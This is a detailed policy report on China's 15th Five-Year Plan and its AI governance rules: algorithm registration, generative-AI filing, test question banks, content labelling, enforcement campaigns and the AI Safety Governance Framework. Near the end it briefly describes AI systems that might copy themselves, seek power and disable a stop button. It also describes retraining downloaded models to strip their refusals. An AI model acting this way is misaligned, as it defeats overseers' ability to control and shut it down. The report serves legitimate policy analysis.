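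aisafetychina points out that this language closely follows remarks by Xi Jinping at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. It infers that policy interest in risk management, and in preparing for emergencies that AI makes possible, will probably stay high. That seems right, because officials have good reason to act on a phrase that comes from the Party leader.

Chinese planners use this vocabulary for many kinds of risk, so it is less distinctive than it may seem to a reader who comes from AI safety. The plan also calls for a full-lifecycle safety management system for buildings, where it uses the plain verb "establish", and it mentions monitoring and early warning in its passages on unemployment, natural disasters, infectious disease and strategic minerals. The use of these terms for AI shows that planners count it among the things that need such management, but not which dangers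 they had in mind.

Section 3 of Chapter 14 also uses "push to establish" for a global AI governance framework, which China cannot create alone. This suggests that the phrase commits the government to an effort rather than a result. A domestic risk management system needs no foreign consent, but it does need several ministries to agree on who does what, which may be why the drafters did not promise it outright. They may also have thought the technology was changing too fast for a firm commitment.

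The NDRC's annual report, published at the same legislative session, is a little more urgent than the plan. According to aisafetychina, it called for "accelerating" the construction of a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. The previous year's report had referred only briefly to integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

### Platforms, deepfakes and privacy

Section 2 also calls for stronger regulation of the data, algorithms, traffic and rules of online platforms, such as shopping and delivery services. It also calls for growth that benefits the businesses and workers who depend on these platforms. The clause does not use the term AI, but it covers many recommendation and scheduling systems that rely on it. The word "algorithms" includes, for example, a delivery company's software for assigning orders, whether or not that software is considered AI.

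The section ends by calling for a crackdown on data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. "Crack down" is the section's most forceful verb, but the plan qualifies it with *yifa* ("according to law"), so the clause relies on existing or future legal prohibitions. The plan also omits *yanli* ("severely"), which it uses for the crackdowns on cybercrime, illegal finance and violations of women's rights.

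All three examples are things that people do with data or AI tools. The clause clearly covers a fraudster who imitates a relative's voice, but not a model that behaves dangerously without anyone intending it, which would have to come under risk management instead. aisafetychina calls the examples a narrow slice of the risks and notes that they are the only concrete ones the plan gives. This list also ends with *deng*, so the police and regulators are not limited to those three.

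### Safety technology and the government's own use of AI

Two more clauses that name AI appear in the plan's passages on research and public administration. Box 8, a list of research priorities, calls for more work on AI data governance and AI safety technology, and for deeper research into "explainable" algorithms, whose results people can trace to reasons. Such algorithms could help an inspector find out why a system refused someone a loan. The box gives no budget for this work and does not specify how much of the effort should go to safety. The same entry also covers high-performance chips, basic software and new model architectures.

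The other clause is Chapter 13's call for "safe, prudent, and orderly" use of large models in government (*anquan*, *wentuo* and *youxu*). Its main verb is still "advance", so officials are to proceed, but carefully. The drafters used a similar formula for coastal nuclear power in the plan's list of energy projects, where it is to proceed actively, safely and in an orderly way. They asked only for orderly progress with AI and other digital technology in medicine, and for industry they often wrote "accelerate".

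The plan's extra caution about AI in government is understandable, since a wrong answer from an official system could deny somebody a benefit and a leak could expose state data. But the plan does not say what prudent deployment requires. It does not mention any test that a model must pass first, any decisions that officials must make themselves, or any way for a citizen to challenge an automated result.

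The next sentence of Chapter 13 calls for AI to support "security governance" through better detection, early warning, command and rapid response. Box 10 proposes AI for public security and for policing cyberspace. Both passages are about using AI to govern, whereas Section 2 of Chapter 14 is about governing AI itself. The two subjects are easy to confuse in a keyword search because the words "AI", "safety" and "governance" occur close together in both. The translation adds to the confusion by describing the proposed arrangement of people, digital persons and robots as "collaborative and safe governance systems", whereas the Chinese refers to a system for governing security in which all three cooperate.

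### The security and rule-of-law chapters

None of the four chapters in Part Fourteen, on national security and public safety, contains the Chinese term for AI, and neither does Chapter 58, on the rule of law. Some of their general clauses could still apply to AI.

Chapter 51, on the national security system, calls for stronger security capabilities in "emerging fields". It also puts political security first, meaning the security of the regime, the political system and ideology. Chapter 52, on economic security, calls for better risk control in new industries and new settings for applying technology. An AI service could come under any part of its cybersecurity section, which covers the protection of critical information infrastructure, security reviews, rules on online content, and defences for "new technologies and new applications".

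Chapter 53, on public safety, covers food, medicines, workplaces and disasters. It says the government will tighten regulation of biotechnology research and development, using the verb *yange* ("make strict"), which is stronger than any verb the plan applies to AI research. The chapter's section on emergency management does not mention serious AI accidents, though they would naturally belong there.

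Chapter 54, on social governance, has a section on "emerging fields", which covers Party organisation and services among new kinds of companies, associations and workers, not new technology. Chapter 58 promises better legislative planning and faster work on laws for finance, tendering and other fields. AI could be included only under "other".

Part Fifteen, on defence, calls for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces and of the means to counter them, but attaches no safety conditions.

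### Is AI safety new to a five-year plan?

aisafetychina headed its analysis with the claim that AI safety enters China's Five-Year Plan "for the first time". Its own text then qualifies the headline, because the 14th plan had already called for faster innovation in AI safety technology.

That earlier clause was in a passage on cybersecurity and concerned technology that China should develop. The 14th plan also proposed regulatory frameworks for driverless vehicles and a few other digital services, together with better laws and rules for ethics review. So neither AI safety nor the regulation of AI products was entirely new in 2026. The 15th plan adds a set of provisions that treat AI as a field of regulation in its own right, with registration, assessment, responsibility and risk management in one place. Box 8 contains a successor to the old clause on safety technology, which is now a small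 part of these provisions.

The Party Recommendations of October 2025 contain one sentence on AI governance, which calls for strengthening it and for improving laws and regulations, policies and systems, application norms and ethics guidelines. The plan repeats that four-part list almost exactly. It also covers registration, transparency, security assessment, rights in outputs, the responsibilities of the three groups and full-lifecycle risk management. The earlier sentence mentions none of these, so they were added over the following months. They fill in detail under a heading that the Party had already chosen, and most are procedures that regulators were already using.

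The plan is less specific than the Party's Recommendations about which emerging fields need stronger national security capabilities. The Recommendations named AI, along with data, biology, space and several others. Chapter 51 of the plan repeats the instruction without the list. Officials who know the Recommendations will probably still read "emerging fields" as including AI, but a reader who searches only the plan would miss it.

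The legislature made no substantive changes to the plan's provisions on AI governance and safety. In the final version, Section 2 of Chapter 14 matches the State Council's draft character for character, and the clauses on AI safety technology and on large models in government are also unchanged. There were small edits nearby: officials are now to speed up their work on rules for data trading, and Chapter 51 has a new phrase about using science and technology to support national security.

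The 2026 Government Work Report called for "improving AI governance", the first such language in any of these reports, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Overall, according to the newsletter, the five-year plan raises the status of AI safety without breaking sharply from the policy of 2024 and 2025, and the comparison of texts supports that.

### Why the counts of AI mentions differ

Published counts of how often the plan mentions AI vary widely. aisafetychina refers to "all 30 mentions", the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found more than 50, and another count is 52.

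The Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, occurs 53 times in the adopted text, 30 times in the ordinary paragraphs and 23 times in the numbered boxes that list projects. The newsletter does not explain its method, but its figure is the same as the count without the boxes. A search can easily miss an instance where the term breaks across two lines, which could explain a total of 52, one short of the full count.

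Counting in English gives yet another result. The translator wrote "AI agents" and "multimodal AI" for shorter Chinese terms that do not include *rengong zhineng*, which adds to the count. But a search for "AI" misses the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization because the translation spells out its name.

The counting method matters most in comparisons over time. Compared with Martin Chorzempa's count of six mentions in the 14th plan, the increase appears to be either fivefold or ninefold, depending on whether the boxes are included. Neither figure is a good measure of how much the plan addresses safety. Box 10, on AI Plus, contains 17 of the 53 mentions, seven of them in its title and headings, while Section 2 of Chapter 14 contains three.

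### What the plan leaves out

The plan does not name any frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable AI systems, such as help with weapons, very large cyberattacks or loss of human control. It applies the word "controllable" to supply chains, computing hardware and investment risk, but never to the behaviour of an AI system.

People at the same political meetings did talk about such dangers. According to aisafetychina, Qi Xiangdong warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks far easier. Qi is chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a member of the national advisory body that meets alongside the legislature. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Both men sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in raising the alarm. The industry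 minister, Li Lecheng, who does not share that interest, also stressed that AI must remain under people's control.

The newsletter defends the plan's focus on general mechanisms as sensible for a document that must stay relevant for five years. The argument has some merit, since a list of AI dangers from early 2026 could look dated by 2030. But the plan does name specific hazards in other fields. The environment chapter lists endocrine disruptors, antibiotics and microplastics among the new pollutants to control, and Box 8 includes a project to defend the Earth against asteroids. A short reference to loss of control or to weapons would have fitted the document's style, so its absence was probably a choice or the result of a failure to agree.

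The plan also sets no threshold for computing power, capability or number of users at which a developer's duties would begin or increase. The term "tiered management" implies that such thresholds will exist, but the plan leaves others to set them.

The AI governance clauses have no deadlines apart from the end of the plan period in 2030. Even that is a weak limit, because officials could arguably comply by "exploring" liability rules for five years without writing any.

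Finally, Section 2 of Chapter 14 does not make any agency responsible for carrying them out. The plan never mentions the CAC. Five-year plans often leave such details to later documents, but this one does assign responsibility in some other areas of safety. It divides the work on food and medicine safety among industry regulators, local authorities and companies, and it holds Party and government leaders jointly responsible for workplace safety.

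## How do the existing registration, labelling and assessment rules work?

The procedures that officials are to strengthen under the plan come mainly from four sets of rules, which cover recommendation algorithms (2022), deep synthesis (2023), generative AI services (2023) and labels on AI-generated content (2025). The CAC issued them with other ministries and leads their enforcement. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), Han Kun lawyers 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 date the start of the system to 2022. They think it had largely taken shape by 2026, when the government added rules on human-like AI services.

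Under the first three sets of rules, a company has to register its algorithm and carry out a security assessment if its service has "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization". Roughly, this means the service could influence what many people think or get them to act together, but the rules don't define the terms further. A public chatbot that answers questions on any subject almost certainly qualifies, while software that schedules the lifts in an office block does not.

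### Recommendation algorithms (2022)

The oldest rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (English translation by DigiChina, 2022), took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to provide information to users, including algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results, or dispatch work. They cover video feeds, for example, and delivery companies' systems for assigning orders.

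Companies must explain the basic principles of their algorithms to users and let them switch off personalised recommendations. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and delivery platforms must protect their workers' pay and rest. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream value orientations" and stop the spread of illegal information. An earlier draft banned discriminatory or biased user tags, but the final version dropped this ban.

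A company whose service meets the public-opinion threshold has ten working days from launch to register. It submits the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish. The national or provincial CAC office then has 30 working days to issue a registration number, which the company must display. Article 25 requires the office to accept the application if the materials are complete, so registration looks more like a check of the paperwork than approval of the algorithm. Under a separate article, the CAC, together with the police and the telecoms and market regulators, can assess the algorithm itself and set a deadline for fixing problems.

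A company that fails to register first gets a warning and an order to register. If it refuses or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine is small for a large platform, but a news or video app that cannot publish anything new would quickly lose its audience.

### Deep synthesis (2023)

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar technology to generate or edit content. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. The definition includes text and question-and-answer dialogue, although people often describe the provisions as rules on deepfakes. The provisions therefore covered chatbots before the government wrote rules specifically for generative AI.

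The rules cover service providers, their users and "technical supporters", meaning organisations that supply the technology behind a service. Providers must check users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number, before letting them publish. They must also review what users type and what the system produces, keep logs and report illegal content. If a tool can edit a face or voice, the provider must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent.

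Providers and technical supporters must carry out a security assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, or that could produce material affecting national security. They can do this themselves or hire a professional body. App stores must also check a service's assessment and registration, and remove the service if it breaks the rules.

The CAC, the telecoms authorities and the police inspect these services. If they find a large security risk, they can ask a provider to stop registering new users or suspend other parts of the service. The rules contain no scale of fines. They refer officials to existing laws and call for heavier penalties when the consequences are serious.

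### Generative AI services (2023)

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company without its own app can still be a provider, because the definition includes offering a model through a programming interface (API) that other companies' software can call.

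These measures cover earlier stages of development than the previous rules did. Providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information, unless another legal ground applies. They must write clear instructions for the people who label data and check samples of their work. Once the service is running, they must keep users' inputs confidential and take steps to prevent children from becoming addicted to it. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter.

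During an inspection, officials can require a company to explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. This is probably the strongest form of transparency in the existing rules, although the information goes to regulators and not to the public. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

Penalties again come mostly from other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which gained an article on AI in January 2026. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

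### Labels on AI-generated content (2025)

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They apply to providers already covered by the three earlier sets of rules, and add duties for social media platforms, app stores and users. Providers must add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to the file's metadata.

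A platform must check each file a user uploads. If it finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must say that it *may* be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as *suspected* AI output. Users must declare AI-generated material when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label.

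If someone removes the hidden label and doesn't declare that the content is AI-generated, the platform has to detect it unaided, and may not. The measures ban such concealment but leave the penalties to other laws and rules, which the CAC, the police and the telecoms and broadcasting regulators enforce.

### Algorithm registration and generative AI registration

Chinese regulators run two registration systems that English-language reports often confuse. One, set up by the 2022 rules, covers algorithms. The other covers generative AI services and has two routes, depending on whether a company offers its own model or builds on one that the CAC has already listed.

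| Procedure | Chinese term | What it covers | Who completes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | 算法备案 (*suanfa bei'an*) | An algorithm in a service that can influence the public | National or provincial CAC |
| Generative AI filing | 生成式人工智能服务备案 (*bei'an*) | A public generative AI service | National CAC, with applications through its local offices |
| Generative AI app registration | 登记 (*dengji*) | An app or function that directly calls a filed model | Local CAC office |

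The legal text adds to the confusion because Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and algorithm registration but does not describe a separate filing for the whole service. The CAC nevertheless runs one and cites the Interim Measures as its basis. Companies treat algorithm registration and the service filing as separate tasks. In *人工智能时代的合规挑战与法律应对*, the Fujian lawyer Chen Chengzheng (2026) lists algorithm filing and large-model filing separately among the work he has done for clients.

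English translation makes the two procedures harder to tell apart. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) uses "registered" for both the city's more than 200 filed models and its 147 apps, which went through the lighter local procedure.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures do not include algorithm registrations.

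Both numbers have grown quickly. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filings and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore added 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025, while the number of registered apps more than doubled. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gave a total of 731 apps at the end of August, so the total rose by 224 in the next two months.

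The notice does not give the number of applications that the CAC rejected or companies withdrew, so the totals show that many services are registered but not how hard it is to register one.

### Example: a company launches a public chatbot

A Chinese company that wants to offer the country's public a chatbot built on its own language model must carry out a security assessment under the Interim Measures, but the Measures don't set thresholds for passing. Those are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard on the basic security of generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

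The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk with its application. The drafters included companies that have to meet the standard, among them DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

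#### Checking the training data

Before collecting data from a website or other source, the Hangzhou company checks a random sample for "illegal and unhealthy" information. If more than 5 percent of the content is such information, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it checks another sample and may not train on the source's data if the sample exceeds the same limit.

The standard counts 29 types of risk as illegal or unhealthy, ranging from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to gender discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. If 60 of 1,000 pages sampled from a web forum are pornography, the forum is over the limit at 6 percent, and the company has to drop all of it, including the 940 acceptable pages.

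The company then filters everything that remains, using keywords, classification software or human checks. To test the filtering, assessors examine by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They also check at least 10 percent of the data with software, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

Other checks concern where the data came from and whether the company had permission to use it. The company needs licences for open-source data, contracts for data it bought and records of data it collected itself. It may not collect web pages whose owners have used the standard protocol to exclude crawlers. If it uses data from outside mainland China, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, it must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not specify.

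#### Testing the answers

The company must also build three banks of test questions. The largest must have at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers, covering 31 types of risk: the 29 that apply to the training data, plus inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

A second bank has at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should *not* refuse, and is meant to catch a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects.

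Assessors draw samples from these banks and compare the results with fixed pass marks.

| What assessors test | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
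| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

In the smallest permitted samples, the company's chatbot could give 100 risky answers out of 1,000 and answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and still pass. The standard defines model-generated content as what comes directly from the model, before any further processing. This suggests that the company cannot raise its score by placing a filter between the model and the user. A finished product with good filters should therefore do better than the 90 percent pass mark.

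The assessment also covers the company's systems and staff. The company must look for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a model misbehave, and keep the computers that train the model separate from those that run it. It must also have enough people to monitor the service. Users must have a convenient way to stop the company from training on what they type, with a suggested maximum of four clicks from the main screen.

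#### Provincial and central review

Once it has its results, the company applies through the CAC office in its area, and the national CAC completes the filing. The Interim Measures set no time limit for this, whereas algorithm registration has a limit of 30 working days. The company must also register its algorithm under the 2022 rules. When it registers or undergoes a security assessment, it must submit information on how it will label its output.

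An app that directly calls another firm's filed model, through an API or by other means, needs only local registration, so the company could have taken this shorter route if it had built its chatbot that way. This saves a small developer from repeating tests on a model it did not make. But whether local registration is enough may depend on how much the developer changes the model. If it downloads a model and retrains it on its own data, the result could give quite different answers from the version that the CAC filed, and it is unclear whether "other means" covers this case.

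After approval, the company must display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A registered app displays what the CAC calls its "go-online number" (*shangxian bianhao*). The term suggests that officials expect apps to be registered before launch.

#### Visible and hidden labels

The company now needs to label what its chatbot produces. The details are in a second standard, GB 45438-2025, which is mandatory and so has no "T" in its number. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard, argues that compliance staff may find the standard more useful than the law because it gives concrete instructions.

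For a chatbot, the company can keep a notice such as "AI-generated" on the screen, beside the answers or at the edge or in the background of the window. Each picture the chatbot makes needs a text label at an edge or corner, with lettering at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shortest side. A video must display its label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio file can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

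The hidden label goes in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. It records that AI made the file, who provided the service and a unique number for the item. The company may also embed a digital watermark in the content itself, but the standard does not require one. Metadata is easier to lose than a good watermark. For example, a screenshot is a new file and would not normally keep the original picture's metadata.

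Users can ask for a copy with no visible label, for example to use a picture in an advertisement. The company may provide it if the user agreement makes clear that the user becomes responsible for labelling, but it must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

#### Changing the model later

After passing the safety assessment, the company still has to update its keyword list at least weekly and its question banks at least monthly under the national standard. After an "important" update to the model, it must repeat the assessment in-house and keep a record. It must report any changes to its algorithm registration details to the CAC within ten working days.

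The standard does not define "important update". Replacing the model with a much larger one would surely count, but companies constantly make small changes to their models, and these can add up to a large one. Each company has to decide when to test again, though an inspector may later ask to see its records.

Extending a service to new types of device can also lead to a new filing. A headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed filing for use on tablets and laptops. Yet the CAC recorded a change to only one filed service in September and October 2026, when it had more than 1,100 on its list. Developers must have updated far more models than that, so most updates probably don't lead to a public change in the filing, unless companies file new versions as new services.

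### What falls outside the rules

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Hangzhou company could train and test its model for a year before filing anything. It could also keep a model of any capability for its own engineers, even one stronger than its public model. Other laws, such as those on data and personal information, would still apply.

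The measures also do not cover a Chinese company that sells a service only to customers abroad, because coverage depends on where the public using the service is, not where the developer is. A foreign chatbot available in mainland China is covered, and the CAC can have other agencies block it if it does not comply.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's help. The Interim Measures do not mention open weights. They define a provider as somebody who uses the technology to provide a service, so the duty to file seems to fall on the company that builds a public chatbot from the weights. A person who runs the model privately on a laptop provides no service to the public, so they seem to have no duty to file.

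The developer might still have duties as a "technical supporter" under the deep synthesis rules, if publishing weights counts as technical support. Those rules date from 2022, though, and their drafters do not seem to have had downloadable language models in mind. Many Chinese developers both publish weights and run a chatbot, and running the chatbot brings them into the filing system.

This leaves a gap, because a filing covers a service but not copies of the model's weights. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, however high the pass mark was in the original assessment. Chinese policy nevertheless favours open models. Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's collection on the plan, notes that China and the United States both view open-source AI positively despite its safety risks.

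### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC enforces these rules largely through campaigns. In each one, it announces targets, puts pressure on local offices and platforms for a few months, and then publishes totals. It ran campaigns on AI misuse in 2025 and 2026.

The 2025 campaign lasted three months, according to China Daily (2025). The first phase targeted illegal AI applications and poor labelling, and the second targeted impersonation, rumours and pornography. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported that officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products by June, including mini-programs, web applications and agents. Officials also removed over 960,000 pieces of content and deactivated nearly 3,700 accounts, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*.

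Some of this work did concern registration. In Shanghai, the local CAC office looked for six types of violation, including unregistered AI services, tools that "undress" people in photographs and tools that clone voices without permission. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that the city had about 2,700 noncompliant agents taken down.

After the labelling measures took effect, the CAC acted against people who posted AI-generated content without a label. In February 2026, TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported that 13,421 accounts had been penalised and more than 543,000 items deleted. Examples included invented incidents and the impersonation of public figures.

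A four-month campaign that began on 30 April 2026 targeted problems including disinformation, harm to children and low-quality AI content that officials call "digital swill". Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that officials would also check whether large models had met registration requirements and undergone proper safety reviews. By early July the CAC had removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). It had also removed nine open-source datasets, which shows that regulators are willing to act on training data as well as finished services.

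That is about four times as many products as in the first phase of 2025, over a similar period. The increase could reflect stricter enforcement, but there were also far more AI products to find, and the CAC may have counted them differently.

In September, Xinhua reported that the second phase had deleted more than 5.6 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Of the seven groups of typical cases in the accompanying notice, six concerned social media accounts, such as those that used AI to rewrite classic novels, fake disaster scenes or make disturbing cartoons for children. The seventh concerned AI products whose agents produced sexual or other harmful material. If the operators refused to correct this, officials could warn or fine them, remove the product from app stores or shut it down. The notice did not specify the size of the fines.

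None of the seven groups involves a company that falsified its training-data checks or failed to reassess a model after an update. Regulators may handle such matters privately during filing. But the public evidence of enforcement is mostly about what people post, so it is little help in judging whether developers follow the standard once they have their filing number.

### Do the tests focus on the right dangers?

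Critics often say the system gives more weight to political content than to what a powerful model could help someone do. The legal scholar Mimi Zou makes a related point in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describing the 2023 measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content.

The national standard gives this criticism some support. Its first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values", and the first three entries in that group are subverting the state, harming national security or the national image, and promoting separatism. Like the plan, the standard lists no frontier risks. Its 31 types of risk do not include help with weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of human control.

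The required number of questions also varies by risk. The main question bank needs at least 50 questions for each type of risk in the groups on socialist values and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others. The bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover only those two groups. "Endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" is in a later group, so a company can meet the minimum requirements without any refusal questions on it.

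The scoring increases the imbalance. The standard sets a pass mark for the whole sample but not for individual risks. Suppose the Hangzhou company has a bank of 2,000 questions and includes the minimum of 20 for each of the seven types of harm to other people's rights, such as danger to health, defamation and invasion of privacy. Those 140 questions are 7 percent of the bank. A model that failed all of them and answered everything else properly would score around 93 percent and pass. The eight types in the socialist-values group need at least 400 questions, a fifth of the bank, so a model that failed all of those would fail the test.

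However, the socialist-values group also includes terrorism, violence, pornography and false information, which developers in other countries test for too. A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb could fail under terrorism or national security, even though the standard has no separate entry for weapons. The standard also includes a bank of questions that a model must answer, which somewhat limits how cautious the model can be about politics. The standard is meant for public services that can shape opinion, so there is reason for it to concentrate on what those services tell people.

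This reply works better for harmful answers than for dangerous abilities. A question bank can show whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, but not whether the underlying model could find and exploit the flaws itself if someone connected it to the right tools or removed its refusals. To find that out, testers would have to give the model a realistic task and measure how far it gets, which the standard does not require. A developer could therefore meet every pass mark without learning whether its model has such abilities.

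## What would managing AI risk over the full life cycle involve?

An AI system's life cycle runs from design to retirement. China's registration rules focus on the period around launch. The plan calls for officials to look at the whole cycle but does not list the steps.

The fullest official account of those steps is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide that China's cybersecurity standards committee first published in 2024 and has updated every year since. Under the latest version, companies should build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

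Suppose a company builds an AI agent that schedules repairs on a city's power grid. At the design stage, the company would decide which equipment the agent may switch off without asking a person. During development, it would check the training data and look for ways to trick the agent. It could then launch the agent in one district, record every command, and have staff practice taking over by hand. When the company replaced the agent, it would have to cancel the old passwords, because an attacker could use a forgotten account that still had access to the grid.

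### Where the wording comes from

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held its first study session on AI since 2018. As usual at these sessions, an outside expert gave a lecture, this time Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and Xi Jinping made a speech. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) shows that Xi spent most of his speech on chips, software, data and industrial uses of AI.

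In one passage, Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws, policies, application norms and ethics guidelines, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

The plan contains both lists. The Party Recommendations have only the first, so the plan's drafters must have taken the second from Xi's speech or from a document that quoted it. They made one change, replacing "technology monitoring" with "safety monitoring" (*anquan jiance*). The new term suggests watching for faults and attacks, whereas the original could include tracking how capable AI is becoming. But the change may mean little, since the 2026 version of the framework uses Xi's original words.

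Xinhua's account of the speech does not contain the phrase "full life cycle". The drafters may have taken it from the September 2025 version of the framework, which arranged its safety guidelines by life-cycle stage, or they may have used it because it is a stock phrase in Chinese planning.

According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Xi's wording is much more specific than earlier policy, which called for "forward-looking" prevention or a system of safety supervision. The wording is closer, in ChinaTalk's view, to papers that China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes circulated at the Paris AI summit in early 2025. If so, specialists' vocabulary took about a year to reach a five-year plan.

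Xi has since gone further than the plan. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he stressed that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

Two bodies under the CAC published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025: TC260, the standards committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei also contributed.

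The framework covers nearly 30 risks in three classes. Inherent risks, such as flawed algorithms or insecure data, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from how people use it. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and damage to education. The 2024 version had only the first two classes, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

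Version 2.0 also introduced a way of grading risk based on what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An app that suggests recipes to 50 million people would rate high on scale and low on the other two factors, while an agent that runs a single chemical plant would rate low on scale and high on the other two. The framework leaves regulators in each sector to adapt the grading system, so they would have to decide how to weigh such cases. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

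#### Weapons

The framework warns that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind such weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while answering a question (retrieval-augmented generation). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the framework's warning that extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to design, make and use weapons.

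One proposed remedy is for developers to leave sensitive material on weapons out of the training data. This would reduce the model's own knowledge of weapons, but the model could still find a dangerous paper through a search tool and explain it.

#### Loss of control

The framework does not rule out a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. It describes systems that might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first among its principles and says people should make the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically, and "one-click control", which lets a person stop it.

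A stop button works only if the system cannot disable it. This is fairly easy to ensure for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but harder for an agent with permission to edit files and run programs on the computer where the button is installed.

#### Open models

Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that developers build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The framework proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessment does not deal with criminals, since they have no reason to submit their models for it.

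#### Legal standing

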